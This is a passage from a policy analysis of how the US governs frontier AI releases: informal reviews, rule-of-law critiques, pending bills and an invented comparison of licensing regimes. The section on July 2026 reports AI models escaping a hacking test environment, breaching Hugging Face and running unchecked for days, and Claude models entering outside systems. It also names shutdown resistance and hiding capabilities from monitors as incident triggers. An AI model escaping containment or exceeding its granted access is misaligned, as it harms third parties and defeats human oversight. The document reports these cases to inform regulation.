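It is not publicly known whether the models released in October and November went through the review. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 available to everyone at launch on 9 November, whereas OpenAI had begun with 20 companies in June. Officials may have become more relaxed, or they may have finished a confidential review beforehand. Outsiders cannot tell which, because reviews take place before launch under the framework.

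### The rule-of-law objection

Adam Conner also argues against the system in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, without explicit authority from Congress and "in near-total secrecy". In his view, the programme is voluntary in name only because the export control on Anthropic is an implicit threat to every later developer.

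Conner's main fear is favouritism. The government could secretly accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and reject the Democratic National Committee. A president could delay one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which his family had invested. Officials could also demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. Conner does not claim that any of this has happened, but argues that the public would have no way to find out if it did.

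He does not object to the government restricting dangerous models, and concedes that its action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate". He wants Congress to grant it a temporary power to do so, subject to disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

Legal scholars had raised part of this objection before Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, published on 8 June, Heath (2026) argued that Trump's order relied on broad executive discretion and was meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability.

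The libertarian Cato Institute reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite political direction. It opposes an "FDA for AI", which it expects to favour established companies and punish politically disfavoured ones. Yet it considers the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". An agency set up by Congress has powers limited by statute, and it must decide on technical grounds linked to specific risks, publish its reasons and hear appeals. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate privately to get its models back, and the public learned the government's reasons from the press.

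Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, called for an "FDA for AI" before the administration retreated from the idea, according to Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* The newsletter predicts that companies will delay new models if they cannot tell what might trigger the next restriction.

Cato's comparison holds for ordinary drug approval, but a statute alone would not answer the objection. Export licences and emergency authorisations of medicines both rest on statutes, yet refused applicants have almost no recourse to the courts. A law on AI models would also have to require published criteria and reasons and give developers an effective appeal.

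### The case for asking informally

The best argument for the administration's approach is that it was fast and did comparatively little damage. OpenAI went from a limited preview to a full release in 13 days, while Congress had discussed licensing AI since 2023 without passing a law. No existing statute fitted the problem well. Export control, the nearest available power, had shut down Fable for customers worldwide who already depended on it, whereas the request to OpenAI delayed a product that nobody was using yet.

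Some secrecy is also justified. Publishing a test of hacking ability would show foreign governments which attacks American officials fear, and a developer that knew the questions could train a model to fail the test.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported some government oversight. OpenAI's Sam Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Anthropic's chief executive had called for a power to block dangerous models, days before the government used one against his company.

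The White House has withheld much more than the secrecy argument justifies. Officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish a rough threshold of computing power or capability, as Tech Policy Press suggests, so that developers know whether to expect a review. Knowing the deadlines or how officials choose trusted partners would not help an attacker either.

The companies' cooperation is also weaker evidence than it seems, since one of Axios's sources said the companies wanted to be in the government's "good graces". The need for speed was a good reason to improvise in June, but it does not explain why the framework was still unpublished in October. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, said officials had dismissed the risks, so they had not hired the experts they needed and ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (PYMNTS).

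### When does a request become a permission?

American courts have faced this problem in speech cases. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The commission had no power to ban a book, but one distributor stopped selling the listed titles. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court held that this was unconstitutional censorship.

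In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. The factors it considered included the official's power over the company and whether the company would reasonably perceive a threat. An AI developer might struggle to use these cases, because courts have not settled whether releasing a model counts as speech, but the cases still suggest practical tests for any government request.

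OpenAI agreed, so its case does not show what happens when a company refuses. The nearest example is Anthropic. If David Sacks's account of the Fable dispute is right, Anthropic's penalty for refusing a request was a compulsory licence.

When Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman on 24 June, most of the restrictions in his letter to Anthropic 12 days earlier were still in force. He did not need to mention them for the threat of similar restrictions on OpenAI to be credible. Although the letter probably exceeded the law, a company can lose weeks of sales before a court rules.

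Suppose a delay would cost the company $50 million and an order would cost it $500 million. If refusing the delay has a 10% chance of leading to an order, the expected cost of refusing is also $50 million. The company should therefore agree to the delay whenever that chance is above 10%, even if it is confident of eventually winning in court.

OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it, and announced the full release only after it believed it had the government's approval.

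By these tests, the GPT-5.6 request worked as a licence for those 13 days, whatever the White House called it. The August framework is harder to classify. If a developer can submit a model, hear nothing and release it on the thirty-first day without consequences, silence counts as permission, as it did under the 1938 drug law. But if developers wait for an official to clear them, approval is required in practice, even though the text has not changed. The framework requires neither kind of permission from developers of open models.

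### China's controls on its own models

China has generally required a security assessment before the launch of public chatbots since 2023.

In July 2026, *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) reported that China, like the United States, was tightening control over frontier models, as governments sought a say in when companies release them and who may use them. It is not well established which new measures Beijing has taken, or whether they are legally binding or rely on informal pressure. China's 2023 rules govern services inside the country, so they do not in themselves stop a company from publishing its model weights for foreigners to download.

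Chinese companies were still doing so in the summer. In August, Nolan described open-weight releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test, according to Quartz. Sacks responded that this was "how you lose the AI race."

Delaying the release of an American model protects less if users can soon get a similar model from China. If China withheld its best models from foreign users, American delays would be more effective, and American companies would have less reason to complain about losing customers to Chinese rivals.

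## July to December 2026: bills in Congress, and the three instruments compared on one AI model

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems when some of them broke out of the test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet and operated there unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three cases since April in which Claude models had got into outside companies' systems, using an internet connection that a contractor should not have given them.

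On 23 July, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills that would let the government order a company to stop running a model. Senators were soon negotiating another, and a bill that would require review before release followed in September. None had become law by early December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

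### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, lead the sponsors of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties grow with the size of the developer:

- Every developer of such a model must report a critical safety incident, such as stolen weights or loss of control, within 72 hours.
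- Large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had revenue above $50 million, must also publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements. An outside auditor checks each year that they follow it.
- Very large developers, with at least $10 billion of AI spending and more than $5 billion of revenue over the same period, must also hire an "independent verification organisation" to judge whether the framework is good enough. It reports at least every six months.

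These are design rules, and a company that follows them can release a model whenever it likes. Large developers must register and pay a fee before they develop or operate a frontier model, and this registration would count as a licence under the Administrative Procedure Act. But the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a registration, and the fine for not registering is only $10,000 a day.

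The verification organisations do need a licence in the full sense. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant one only to applicants that had shown that their methods were adequate and that they were independent of the AI industry. An organisation could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This would give the organisation a reason to be strict, even though the developers it inspects are its customers.

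The organisations must assess whether the developer has done enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is close to the gatekeeper's calculation in the first section, and it requires estimates that nobody can yet make reliably. No existing test can distinguish a 1% annual chance of catastrophe from a 3% chance, and that difference can decide whether a model passes. For example, suppose a model brings benefits of $20 billion a year and might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. It passes if the annual chance of catastrophe is 1%, because the expected harm is $10 billion a year, but fails if the chance is 3%, because the expected harm rises to $30 billion.

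### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would create an emergency restriction. It would apply to developers of any size and cover both the release of a model and a company's internal use of it.

1. The Commerce Secretary makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage.
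2. The Secretary gives the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent, and then issues a provisional order. It takes effect as soon as the developer receives it.
3. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share the information behind the order and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
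4. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must make a full written finding and issue a final order, which lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, with a new finding each time.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

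A company that breaks an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so wilfully risks ten years in prison. An order also covers later models trained largely on the restricted model's answers, so the developer cannot avoid it by distilling the model into a new one.

The developer would have much stronger rights under the bill than Anthropic had in June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letters set no criteria for lifting the restriction, but an order under the bill would have to state them, along with any corrective action that would help. The Secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions, and send every order to Congress within three days.

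The right to go to court is limited. No court may review a provisional order until the Secretary has issued a final one, except to hear a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A Secretary who lets the provisional order lapse on day 45 may therefore never have to defend it before a judge. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days, well short of that limit. The Secretary cannot simply repeat a provisional order, because the bill requires a second one to rest on materially different facts.

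Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could try to avoid this limit by giving another reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the danger that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, which is an ordinary reason for an export control. The bill would let a developer sue by arguing that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason, but a court would have to work out the officials' motives.

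The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, so it might apply to an informal request like the one officials made to OpenAI over GPT-5.6. But the bill only makes an improper action unenforceable, which is little help to a company that has agreed to a request because it fears what officials might do next.

According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the bill to its energy and science committees the day it was introduced. As of early September, LegiScan listed no further action.

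### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, combines a design rule with an emergency restriction. It would require companies to be able to cut off particular users, stop a model from answering and shut it down completely. It covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

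The Homeland Security Secretary could order a company to use these controls after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting shutdown, hiding its abilities from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American computer networks, and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

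The order has no time limit. The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but must comply in the meantime, and if the Secretary has not answered after five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also petition a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final order as under the FRONTIER Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

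The bill's definition of an incident may not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which made the bill topical. The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the attack happened during an internal evaluation. The government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the models had escaped from the test environment, because the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. Congress could easily settle the point by rewording the definition.

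The bill would not have covered the dispute over Fable either, because Amazon's researchers had deliberately bypassed the model's safeguards, which is human misuse rather than a system escaping human control. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power could apply to misuse, but only if officials expected the misuse to cause a catastrophe, and Amazon's published findings indicated nothing close to that.

Neither bill could recall weights that a company had already published.

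### Proposals for review before release

Senate negotiators were considering a draft closer to a licence. It would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) takes these terms from a Reuters report based on unnamed aides and others close to the talks. A company could challenge a refusal in federal court.

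Three senators led the negotiations: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. Four days later they had still not published a text and disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

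The reports do not settle whether every developer would have to wait for an answer, as under a licence, or could go ahead unless officials objected in time.

The American AI Security Act leaves similar uncertainty about whether developers would need a licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 18 September. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release, so that the agency could test whether the models would help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This would make part of President Trump's voluntary review compulsory. Mills does not mention a power to refuse release, and without one the bill would require an inspection rather than a licence.

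Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed compulsory testing at the Energy Department in 2025, before a powerful model could reach the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Senate draft | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of instrument? | Design rules and an emergency restriction | A design rule and an emergency restriction | A design rule and a power to block release | Compulsory inspection, possibly a licence |
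| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, through CISA | The government, with details still under negotiation | NSA carries out the review |
| On what standard? | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | The model is unsafe | Usefulness for cyberattacks and certain weapons |
| For how long? | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit stated | Not reported | Not reported |
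| What appeal? | Hearing, then court after a final order | Secretary, or directly to an appeals court | Federal court | Not reported |
| Latest reported step | In two House committees | Introduced on 23 July | No text by mid-September | Introduced on 18 September |

### Vetting, blocking or defending

Third Way, a centre-left think tank, supports mandatory vetting before release. Vetting would have an advantage over emergency orders, because officials would examine a model before customers depend on it. They would also examine every company's model, which would make it harder to single out a developer the government dislikes.

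Vetting requires staff, but not an unworkable number. If five leading developers each submit a new model every two months, officials will have 30 reviews a year. If each review takes 30 days, an average of about two and a half will be under way at once.

The consequences of a late review matter more. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would have to evaluate every frontier model but could not block one. Developers could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. This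 is a reasonable objection to the FRONTIER Act's verification organisations.

A coalition of more than a dozen groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September in a letter published by ARI (2026). The groups asked for binding safety standards set by the government, with compulsory independent evaluation, but did not explicitly ask for a licence. They also wanted states to stay free to pass stricter laws, whereas the Senate draft would override state AI laws.

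The FRONTIER Act partly matches Dario Amodei's June proposal for a power to block models after an outside assessment, with protection against favouritism. Its verification organisations must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours if they find an imminent catastrophic risk, but the Secretary can issue a provisional order before anyone has made a technical assessment. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary but may overrule them. Written reasons and court review would make favouritism easier to detect, but only after the restriction had begun.

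Martijn Rasser, a technology policy analyst, argues for graded remedies short of a shutdown, such as slowing a model down, switching off one ability, excluding some users or moving customers to an earlier version. Both House bills allow such remedies, and the Kill Switch Act directs officials to consider whether a measure would disrupt critical infrastructure. In June, for instance, the government could have asked Anthropic to send all of Fable's coding requests to an older model while it repaired the filter. Programmers would have had a worse product for a few weeks, but everyone else could have kept using Fable as before.

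A partial restriction works only if officials know which part of the model is dangerous and the restriction holds. If someone has found a way around every safeguard, or the model is acting against its developer's instructions, there may be no safe part to leave running. Graded remedies are therefore a good starting point for misuse but a riskier one for loss of control.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the International Center for Law and Economics would rather focus on defending against misuse than on controlling models. Defences have the great advantage of working whichever model an attacker uses. A hospital that has repaired its software, for example, is safer even from an attacker who uses a foreign model or published weights.

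Temporary limits on access can provide some of the time needed to build defences. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them, and protecting a city against a new pathogen takes longer than installing a software update. Restricting access conflicts with building defences mainly when the restriction also excludes the defenders, as the June order did.

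Jeffrey Vagle, a law professor, argues that any licence for publishing model weights should include the constitutional safeguards for licensed speech that came up in the encryption cases.

The House bills only partly meet these conditions. The FRONTIER Act sets short deadlines and makes the government prove its case at the hearing, but delays access to a court. The Kill Switch Act allows an early appeal but does not assign the burden of proof. American courts have not decided whether weights count as speech. Weights are long lists of numbers that hardly anyone can read, so the argument that they are speech is weaker than it was for Daniel Bernstein's source code, but researchers do publish them so that others can study and build on them. Even if the Constitution does not require the safeguards, they would place little burden on the government.

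### One model under three regimes

An invented example shows how differently the three instruments would treat the same model. An American company finishes Sieve, a model that is very good at finding software flaws, on 1 March 2027. In tests its safeguards block 98% of requests for help with an attack. Sieve can find 1,200 serious flaws in widely used software, and how fast people repair them depends on who has access:

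- 200 a month if anyone in the world can use it;
- 120 a month if only Americans can;
- 100 a month if 150 selected organisations can.

On 1 September a foreign rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. Attackers can then use it without any safeguards, and could exploit any flaw that has not been fixed by that day.

The outcome also affects two other people. The head of security at a hospital in Lisbon wants to check the hospital's patient records software. An Indian engineer, who works for the company in California on a temporary visa, maintains Sieve's safeguards and needs direct access to its weights.

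**An ordinary licence.** Suppose Congress has passed a law like the one for new drugs. The company applies on 1 March with its test results. The authority thinks a 2% failure rate needs more study, asks for another round of tests and approves Sieve on 1 August. The hospital gets access that day, because the approval covers everyone. The engineer works as usual throughout, since this law covers release, not development. A licence for training, of the kind Gregory Smith of RAND proposed, might have limited who could access the weights. People have only a month to use Sieve before the rival's release, so they repair 200 flaws.

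**An emergency authorisation for defenders** makes sense only if an ordinary licence is already compulsory, because otherwise the company would need no permission. On 8 March officials declare that there is a significant potential for an emergency. On 1 April they authorise Sieve for 150 organisations that maintain critical software, on weaker evidence than a licence would require. The organisations repair 500 flaws in five months.

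The Lisbon hospital is not on the list. It benefits when its suppliers release patched versions of their products, but nobody checks the records software its own staff wrote. The engineer again continues working.

Under **an export control**, no law requires approval before release, so the company releases Sieve worldwide on 1 March. Somebody soon gets round one of the safeguards, and on 15 March the Commerce Department sends a letter requiring a licence for every foreign user. This would probably be lawful only if Congress had already passed the bill on remote access. The company cannot tell which users are foreign, so it switches Sieve off for everyone. It restores access for Americans on 1 May, after building a system to check citizenship.

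The hospital loses access after two weeks. The company applies for a licence for the hospital on 1 May. If the Commerce Department takes 62 days, its average in 2025, the hospital regains access on 2 July. The engineer loses access to the weights on 15 March and gets a licence on 16 May, so for two months the company has to repair its safeguards without the person who knows them best. Users worldwide repair 100 flaws in the first half of March, and Americans repair 480 from May to August.

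| | Ordinary licence | Emergency authorisation | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | From 1 August | No access | Worldwide until 15 March, then Americans from 1 May |
| Hospital in Lisbon | From 1 August | No access | Until 15 March, then from 2 July |
| Foreign engineer | Unaffected | Unaffected | Locked out from 15 March to 16 May |
| Flaws repaired by 1 September | 200 | 500 | 580 |
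| Flaws still open | 1,000 | 700 | 620 |

The export control results in the most repairs, mainly because nobody had to wait for permission at the start. But the count leaves out attackers, who could also use Sieve from the first day. If they made 1,000 requests in those two weeks, about 20 would have got past the safeguards. American criminals can also apply to use it again from May, because eligibility depends on nationality, not intent.

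The results depend more on speed than on the type of instrument. If the licensing authority had decided by mid-June, users would have repaired as many flaws as under the emergency authorisation. If it had decided on 1 April, they could have repaired 1,000. If the company had needed two more months to build its citizenship checks, the number repaired under the export control would have fallen to 340.

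The two forms of permission also work well together. With an emergency authorisation from April and a full licence from August, defenders would repair 400 flaws and the public would then repair another 200. That total is slightly higher than under the export control, and it would not require an unrestricted launch.

None of the three instruments could stop the foreign rival. If the rival were American, a licensing law would keep its model off the market until the authority approved it, and a licence condition requiring it to monitor users would rule out publishing the weights at all. Export law, by contrast, generally exempts software that its maker has published, so the rival could publish its weights online worldwide while Sieve's developer still needed a licence to answer the hospital's questions.

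### The eight questions answered

The table describes the usual American form of each instrument. Other countries differ on some points, such as court review and time limits.

| | Design rule | Licence | Emergency authorisation | Export control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What triggers it? | Making or selling the product | The product, person or activity | A product and its use in a declared emergency | A mixture of item, destination, recipient and use |
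| 2. Who decides? | An agency writes the rule and enforces it, often through a court | Usually an expert agency | An expert agency, after a cabinet secretary's declaration | Commerce Department, with other departments |
| 3. If the authority is silent? | The activity goes ahead | It usually may not | It may not | It may not if the item needs a licence. Otherwise it may until a letter arrives |
| 4. Who proves what? | The authority must prove a violation | The applicant must meet the full standard | Usually the applicant, on weaker evidence | The exporter supplies the facts, and officials often start from a presumption |
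| 5. How long does it last? | Until the rule changes | For years, or until withdrawn | Until the declaration ends or the agency revokes it | Usually four years for a licence. A letter has no fixed end |
| 6. Public criteria and reasons? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lists are public, but reasons are limited and letters are usually secret |
| 7. Appeal? | To a court | Usually a hearing, then a court | Almost none | Within the department, with almost no access to a court |
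| 8. Withdrawal? | No permission to withdraw, but officials can seek a recall or a fine | Usually after notice and a chance to respond | At the agency's discretion | At any time, without notice |

The third row determines who suffers if the authority is slow or short of staff. In the example, the public loses the use of Sieve during the five months of review, while the authority loses nothing. An emergency authorisation reduces the loss for a chosen group.

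The fourth row, on who bears the burden of proof, matters more for AI than for medicines because the evidence about AI is so often inconclusive. A large trial can usually show whether a drug works, so it may make little difference who had to prove it. Nobody can yet show that the chance of a catastrophe from a particular model is 1% rather than 3%. A developer that must prove its model is safe enough will therefore often fail, and so will a government that must prove the model is too dangerous. Until the tests improve, the choice of who bears the burden will be enough to decide many cases.

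The difference in the seventh row determines how a mistake gets corrected. A drug company can challenge a wrongful refusal in court, but a company under an export control mostly has to persuade or embarrass the officials who made the decision into changing it. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would fall between the two. A model would stay available until the Secretary acted, the government would have to justify the order at a hearing, and a judge could review any restriction the Secretary made final.
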